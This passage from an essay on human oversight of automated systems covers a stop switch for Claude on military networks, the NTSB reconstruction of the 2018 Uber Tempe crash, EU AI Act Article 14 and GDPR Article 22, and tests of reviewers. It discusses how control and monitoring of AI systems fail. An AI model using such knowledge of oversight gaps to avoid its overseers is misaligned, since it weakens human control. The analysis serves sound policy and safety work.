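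For decisions within an operation, the military has the better claim to control the stop function, because it can see what is happening and has to answer for the result. Its claim is weaker when the concern is that the military itself will misuse the model, because the only people able to stop the misuse would be the ones responsible for it. A switch at Anthropic would still be a poor remedy, because it would require a connection into the military's networks. Inspectors or congressional committees with access to classified records could check how the military uses Claude without such a connection.

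Anthropic could also share what it knows about its models with the department without a remote connection. It could send a recall notice when it finds a fault, much as a carmaker does, and the department could send back reports of failures with the secrets removed. The department would decide whether to stop using the model, which might take days and would depend on officials taking the notice seriously. That may be soon enough for a model that summarises intelligence reports, but a fault in a model that helps to aim a weapon has to be found before the department installs it.

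## The Uber test car crash and who answers for the design

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a supervisor in the driver's seat. The supervisor could reach the wheel and the brake, and so had the direct access to the system that Anthropic lacks on classified networks.

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when a car hit her. The car was a Volvo fitted with a driving system Uber was developing. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

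### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | No change |
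| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software registered an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, still in the car's path | The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore never identified her steady movement across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

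Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. When the pause ended, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow gradually and sound an alert.

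Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and at that limit the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking Uber allowed. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy, the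 standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

### Two-tenths of a second

The car travelled about 12 feet between the alert and the impact. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* puts an average driver's reaction time at around 2.3 seconds, more than eleven times as long as Vasquez had. The car's records show that about 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took the wheel three seconds after the system warned her that it was about to hand over control. That handover was routine, so she had no reason to rush, but nobody could have met the time condition in Tempe by waiting for the alert.

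But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and Herzberg was in view long before the alert.

### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The Board found that the operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the street lamps gave enough light to see her. In a police test a few days later, an officer could see a stand-in from 637 feet away, though he was driving at only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

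At the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a bend, where drivers usually look along their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. The Board allowed 2.1 seconds for the car to brake to a stop, which left an attentive operator 3.5 seconds to react from the first detection, or 1.9 seconds from the end of the bend. The Board concluded that she would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

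With a typical reaction time of 2.3 seconds, those figures put the ratio of available time to reaction time between 0.8 and 1.5, or roughly even odds of stopping in time. The Board's calculation is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. At the braking rate the police measured, the Volvo could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. That gives the operator roughly another second and raises the ratio to between 1.2 and 2. An attentive driver would probably have stopped in time, and one who braked a little late would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

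Supervising a car is harder in some ways than driving it. In *Death By Uber 3*, Marc Green, who writes on human factors, criticises the police for relying only on data from drivers of conventional cars, because people who passively monitor a reliable machine respond more slowly. An operator who sees a pedestrian also has to judge whether the car has detected her too and is about to brake. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. A careful operator might have given the car a second to respond, which would have used up more than half of the Board's 1.9 seconds.

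Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. One earlier glance lasted 26.5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel.

The Board concluded that her personal phone distracted her, but her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). In both accounts, her eyes were off the road. Green adds in *Death By Uber 1* that Uber's test procedure required her to monitor those messages. If so, Uber bears more of the blame for the distraction.

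### What Uber assumed about attention

Uber told its operators to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, ready to take over. The design depended on one person staying alert on a route where almost nothing went wrong. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The Board reviewed the research on such monitoring and called people "very poor at this task", for much the same reasons Bainbridge gave in 1983.

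Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then made logging easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people per car. A second person could have spotted Herzberg and would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

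Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators using phones. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the rest. It found no sign of trouble with Vasquez, but nobody appears to have reviewed the recordings from Vasquez's shifts.

Uber also knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that did so, and its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber's software could not anticipate this hazard, so the operator was the main safeguard against it.

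Green, citing Lauren Smiley's article in Wired, reports that some employees warned that a lone operator would get bored and distracted. Days before the crash, a supervisor asked for the second person back, after cars with one occupant had come back damaged. This account is second-hand, but if accurate, it would be important evidence of what Uber's managers knew.

### One conviction

The Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against their loss of attention. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors. The Board does not assign legal blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

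Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the Board's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The Board described lost vigilance as a typical effect of automation, then named the person who had lost it as the probable cause of the crash. The two statements are compatible, since a predictable failure can still cause a crash. But if most operators would eventually have stopped watching, replacing Vasquez would have done little to make the tests safer. Streaming a television show goes beyond drifting attention, but other operators were also caught on their phones, which suggests that her conduct was not unusual.

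The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. The attorney there found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case for a decision on individual charges and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. That analysis mattered because Vasquez's distraction would have been legally irrelevant if nobody could have avoided the crash (Green, *Death By Uber Part 2*).

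Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said the crash "was not a question of if but when" and blamed Uber for sending her out alone.

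Uber settled with Herzberg's family within about ten days. Fortune (2018) pointed out that by settling, the company avoided a court precedent on who is liable for a self-driving car. No court examined what it means to build faulty technology, though the law professor Ryan Calo told Marshall, a reporter for Wired, that a criminal case against Uber might have done so.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it. The blame harms the operator and protects the technology's reputation.

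Her main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and a reading from another tank misled the operators. Managers had also put up with faulty filters for weeks.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced it to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely to form immediately after a well-publicised accident.

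The Tempe crash fits that pattern. Within days, television stations were repeatedly showing video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. The Board first described the software failures two months later.

The idea fits Vasquez less well. She had no say over the pause, the Volvo's brakes or the missing colleague, but she did control where she looked. The Patriot officer whom an Army inquiry wanted to reprimand is a better example, because he had only seconds to stop the missiles. Elish's argument explains why Vasquez drew attention so quickly and the company's decisions drew less, but it does not show that she was blameless. Uber's responsibility is no smaller because she was guilty, since two parties can each be fully responsible for the same death.

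### Whether "structural" excuses negligence

Uber's engineers chose the pause, and its managers decided to use one operator. People also decided how Patriot would fire and which permissions Railway's tokens would have. The main objection to separating structural losses of oversight from deliberate ones is that people choose every architecture, so calling a loss "structural" may make negligence look like an unavoidable property of machines.

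One reply is that mechanism and intent are separate questions. Understanding how people lost the ability to step in helps engineers repair the system, while establishing what the designers knew and wanted helps a court or an employer decide whom to hold responsible. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the repairs would be the same whether Uber's managers were unlucky, careless or reckless. Uber later dropped the pause, changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. These repairs do not settle whether Uber had been negligent, and convicting Vasquez could not have brought them about.

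The reply works only if nobody treats "structural" as a defence. The label can apply to the work of a grossly negligent designer or an unlucky one, so anyone who uses it also has to judge what the designers knew and what else they could have done. The table sets out a scale for that judgement.

| Degree of responsibility | What the designers knew | Evidence for it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
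| Unforeseeable limit | They could not reasonably have expected the failure | No warnings or similar incidents, despite proper testing | No clear example among these cases |
| Unavoidable limit, openly accepted | They knew, but had no workable alternative | Published reasons, and harm kept small | The Perseverance landing |
| Carelessness | They should have known | A missing test or check that is ordinary in the trade | Knight Capital's unchecked server |
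| Known risk | They knew, and had a workable alternative | Internal warnings, rejected safeguards, cost comparisons | Uber's single operator, if the reported warnings reached managers |
| Review designed out | They wanted decisions without individual review | Staffing plans, savings forecasts, their own statements | Cigna's batch denials |

In the last row, the loss stops being structural, because somebody has acted to avoid oversight.

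Uber was at least careless in failing to plan for people crossing outside crosswalks, given its own training course. The pause and the disabled brakes were deliberate choices with technical reasons, but Uber made them while relying on a single person whom it hardly checked. The company relied far too heavily on human oversight, and nothing suggests that it wanted the car to drive without that oversight.

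Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement, but he was writing with hindsight. Uber's quick fix of the radar conflict after the crash shows only that a fix was possible. Documents from before the crash would be better evidence, such as a manager's reply to the request for a second operator. If managers received the warnings and went ahead to save money, they knowingly took a risk. If the warnings never reached them, it would be fairer to call them careless, though the company would also be at fault for not passing the warnings on.

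### How long the rules give a driver

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. It classes the Uber car as Level 3 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, meaning the car drives itself but may prompt a person to take over.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop the car, unless something has seriously failed. Ten seconds is more than four times the average reaction time and 50 times the warning in Tempe. At 60 km/h, the regulation's original top speed, the car covers about 167 metres in that time. A driver who has been reading needs some of that time to look up and understand the traffic.

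A ten-second rule suits limits that the system can predict, such as the end of a motorway. It could not have helped Herzberg, because only 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection and the impact. For such emergencies, Regulation 157 requires the system itself to brake or swerve, a job Uber left to its operator.

A fixed takeover time also affects who gets the blame. Elish describes a similar rule for aircraft, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered at fault. A carmaker could make the same argument about a driver who took eleven seconds to take control.

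Test cars need different rules, because their software is unfinished and may not alert the operator when it needs help. Pennsylvania's guidance, published four months after the crash, calls for a second operator above 25 mph or extra training for a single one. When Uber resumed testing there in December 2018, it used two people even though its cars drove no faster than 25 mph. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Arizona had added no such requirements by the time of the Board's report.

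The newest international rules cover vehicles that do not need a human to take over. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the aim is to set common safety requirements and a shared way of testing against them. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, which the Board had found missing at Uber. A proposed parallel set of technical rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires evidence that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the cars are in use.

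Under these rules the manufacturer cannot count on an attentive driver to make up for a gap in the software, so the car's response when it can no longer continue matters a great deal. The drafters were still amending the requirements for this fallback in the final version that June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). CTV News reports that the framework does not cover assisted driving, where a person still has to watch the road the whole time, as Vasquez had to, and take over whenever the software fails.

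## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: a legal duty to keep oversight possible

The United Nations rules cover only vehicles, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, covers every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A company that sold a high-risk system nobody could oversee would break this rule even if it had not meant to avoid oversight and the system had never harmed anyone. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for people to respond, so how it applies to a system that acts faster than anyone can review is open to argument.

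### Duties of the provider and the deployer

AI can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, or it can be built into a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a company cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for.

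Most of Article 14 sets out duties for the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, to identify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. The safe state matters because switching off a system that controls dangerous equipment can also cause harm.

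The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

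For most high-risk systems, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a number of reviewers or a time for each review, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A provider could therefore supply a system with a good override function to an office that gives two people a thousand cases an hour. A regulator could argue that they lack the "necessary support", but whether the Act limits workload would depend on how a court interpreted that phrase.

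The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. It adds that the check should not cause unnecessary delay and that an automatic log entry for each confirmation could be enough.

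Two entries in a log do not prove that two people looked carefully. If the second person just follows the first, the pair will catch no more wrong matches than one person would. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### When the rule applies, and to whom

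Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It and the other rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

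Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment system sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 14. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems that public authorities use.

Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Patriot, Lavender and Claude on classified networks would be outside the Act even if a European army used them. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, the Act could apply if a police force adopted a military system for ordinary police work. Trading programs and general coding agents are not on the high-risk list, and cars come under separate vehicle-safety rules.

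### What the law requires of a system that is too fast to review

On a strict reading, Article 14 bars providers from selling a high-risk system that acts before anyone can respond. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use", and nobody can override an action that is already irreversible. This reading gets some practical support from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation.

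The wording of Article 14 weakens the strict reading. It requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they review every action. Someone who watches a system for an hour, sees a bad pattern and switches it off has overseen it. The lawmakers explicitly required approval before each action for biometric matches, but they put no similar requirement in the general rule.

A less drastic reading would allow the system but require the provider or deployer to slow it down until a person can approve each action. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, comes close to this reading, though it is not legally binding. It usually recommends having a person in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It advises against letting the system act and reviewing its actions afterwards, since harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse.

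AESIA also acknowledges that approving every action is often impossible because there are too many. In its example of such approval, a doctor validates each dose that an insulin system proposes, which works if there are a few doses a day. But a pump that adjusted the dose every five minutes would make 288 decisions a day, and a doctor with 100 such patients would have to approve 20 a minute, day and night.

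Under the remaining reading of Article 14, limits that people set beforehand can count as human oversight. The article requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and overseers need the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate". Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which are much like preset limits. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues for adjusting controls, including human oversight, to how severe and uncertain the risk is.

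Proportionality can also require more oversight. A fast and dangerous system needs stronger measures than a slow, harmless one, so a provider cannot cite speed as a reason to do less. Under the recital, the system should respond to its human operator as well as having built-in constraints. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A provider that relies on preset limits would therefore still need to give somebody a way to stop the system.

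Technical standards will probably settle much of what Article 14 requires in practice, because a provider that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In August 2026 the German standards institute, DIN, published a draft on human oversight for comment, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its contents list includes clauses called "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", and divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. The drafters evidently expect some high-risk systems to be too fast for people, which is hard to reconcile with reading Article 14 as a ban on all such systems. DIN's comment period ended on 7 October, and the final wording may differ.

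No court has decided the question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) says that further guidance on the high-risk requirements will follow and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A power grid with a two-second window

Suppose an AI system protects an electricity grid that serves 400,000 homes. When a line fails, the overload spreads within two seconds unless something reduces demand. The system can cut off some homes in 0.3 seconds. A human operator needs 20 seconds to notice the alarm, 40 to understand it, 20 to decide and 10 to act. The total is 90 seconds, which is 45 times the two seconds available.

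Before installing the system, engineers could limit each power cut to 20,000 homes, exclude hospitals, and have the power return after ten minutes unless an operator extends the cut. The table compares this with the other two readings.

| Reading of Article 14 | When a line really fails | When the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast, so unlawful | No AI protection | No AI cut |
| Must wait for approval | Approval comes 88 seconds too late | Operator refuses the cut |
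| May act within preset limits | 20,000 homes lose power and the rest keep it | 20,000 homes lose power until the operator restores it |

With the limits, homes lose about 500 home-hours of electricity in a false alarm if the operator restores power after 90 seconds, compared with 10,000 if the system had cut off everyone. Even if nobody is in the control room, the power returns after ten minutes, and the loss is about 3,300 home-hours. The engineers would also have to limit how often the system can act, because otherwise it could cut off a different 20,000 homes every minute.

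For this task, the most sensible reading of Article 14 is that it allows oversight through preset limits. The strict reading would not even guarantee human oversight, because the company could replace the AI with a conventional relay that acts just as fast and falls outside the Act. The operator cannot prevent the first cut but can reverse it and switch the system off, two abilities that Article 14 lists.

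The answer changes if the same software also chooses which streets will lose power for maintenance tomorrow. A person could check that decision in minutes, and the delay would do almost no harm, so a provider would struggle to argue that preset limits alone were proportionate. The law is therefore best read as requiring a delay where people can use the time and the delay does little harm, and accepting preset limits where waiting would defeat the system's purpose. If neither reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the provider should not sell the system.

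### When a human step does not count under the GDPR

The EU already has a law against nominal review of some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

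An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the computer proposes. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities required meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* summarises this position and adds that the reviewer needs the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

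The Court of Justice extended this protection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even if a human step follows. In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts.

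These rulings concern what people actually contributed to a decision, while Article 14 concerns what a system's design allows them to do. An insurer in Europe could therefore breach the GDPR if its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, even if its software had an excellent override button and met Article 14. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations look to the GDPR for guidance when they plan oversight under the AI Act.

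Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals from automated decisions about them, so it would not apply to a grid failure or a bad trade. Its exceptions let some organisations fully automate a decision and involve a person only if somebody objects. This works when the decision is reversible and people know they can object, but few of Cigna's patients appealed.

### Ben Green's objection

Both laws are based on the assumption that a suitably placed person can catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared the tasks given to people in 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people perform those tasks. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies call for.

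Green argued that such policies can fail and also help an agency justify using a flawed algorithm. The agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and the public then accepts a system it might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, much as blame fell on the operator of Uber's test car.

He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

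Later evidence supports much of his diagnosis. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The European Commission's research centre studied 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

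People overseeing an automated system may also lack the time or permission to overrule it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the software, but they had too many cases and too little training. More training would not have been enough, because some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

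Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, similarly criticises Article 14 for presuming "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, interpret and stop a system. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing there is no evidence that oversight works. That claim is too strong, because people in Yan's experiment who approved each of an agent's actions blocked most of its overreach. Oversight works to some degree in some conditions, so there is good reason to measure it before relying on it.

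### What defenders of oversight can reply

The EDPS acknowledges that organisations use reviewers to excuse defective systems, but it still wants oversight as one safeguard among several. It adopts four conditions from a study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. If a condition is not met, the organisation should fix that, and the EDPS places much of that responsibility on employers rather than individual reviewers.

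The Act's defenders can also answer the charge that it legitimises bad systems by pointing to its separate requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Human oversight is meant to deal in particular with the risks that remain once those requirements are met. A provider could not lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because a person checks its output. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so evidence that reviewers cannot catch errors would count against the provider.

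Something would also have to replace the reviewer. A person looking at an unusual case can notice something the designers never thought of, and someone wrongly refused a benefit needs a person to complain to. Green's proposal would still involve people, but public approval for each algorithm would be slow, and it suits a government agency much better than a private employer choosing recruitment software.

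These replies are persuasive only if somebody checks whether the oversight is effective. Otherwise a provider can claim to comply by describing its override button, and a deployer by describing its training course. Green and the defenders largely agree on this, although Green wants proof of effectiveness before anyone uses the system.

### Testing the reviewers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias, but this does not show that anyone would press the button in time. In an experiment, researchers record whether overseers working with the system notice errors and correctly override them. Experiments cost much more, need specialists, and may have to be repeated when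 the software or the staff changes.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. The Polish job centres, for example, could have ticked the box for an override function. It would be safer to require an experiment whenever an undetected error could do serious harm, whatever the checklist shows.

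Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose "explicit tests of reviewing power", in which organisations would check whether reviewers have the time, evidence, expertise and authority to judge independently, and whether those who do so are protected. For safety-critical decisions, they would set a minimum review time and specify in advance which failures would halt a system. They would measure the average review time, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override the system or pass a case to someone senior. The paper reports no new experiment, but organisations could collect all of these figures.

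Planting errors is the most direct of these tests. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least nine errors in ten, a regulator would need to see the reviewer catch 29 planted errors in a row, because someone who catches exactly nine in ten would have only a 4.7% chance of doing that. If one case in a hundred contains a planted error, the test takes 2,900 cases, or about 97 hours at two minutes each. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but also make it easier, since people seem to judge better when bad cases are common.

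AESIA recommends a similar "forced error" mode but would allow it only in test environments, because a false output in live use could cause a real mistake. The precaution is reasonable, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest periodic blind tests. An organisation could run these in its normal queue if it could reliably remove each planted case before anyone acted on it.

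A manager could test a reviewer's authority with a drill in which the reviewer orders the system to stop, and record how long that takes and whether anyone tries to talk the reviewer out of it. The World Economic Forum article also recommends that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and regular practice at doing the work without AI so that reviewers keep their skills.

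The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, so some testing may become routine for providers. But for most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before it sells the system, and any reviewers it tests at that stage are unlikely to be the people who will do the job. The deployer hires the eventual reviewers and sets their workload, but Article 26 does not expressly require it to test whether they can catch an error.
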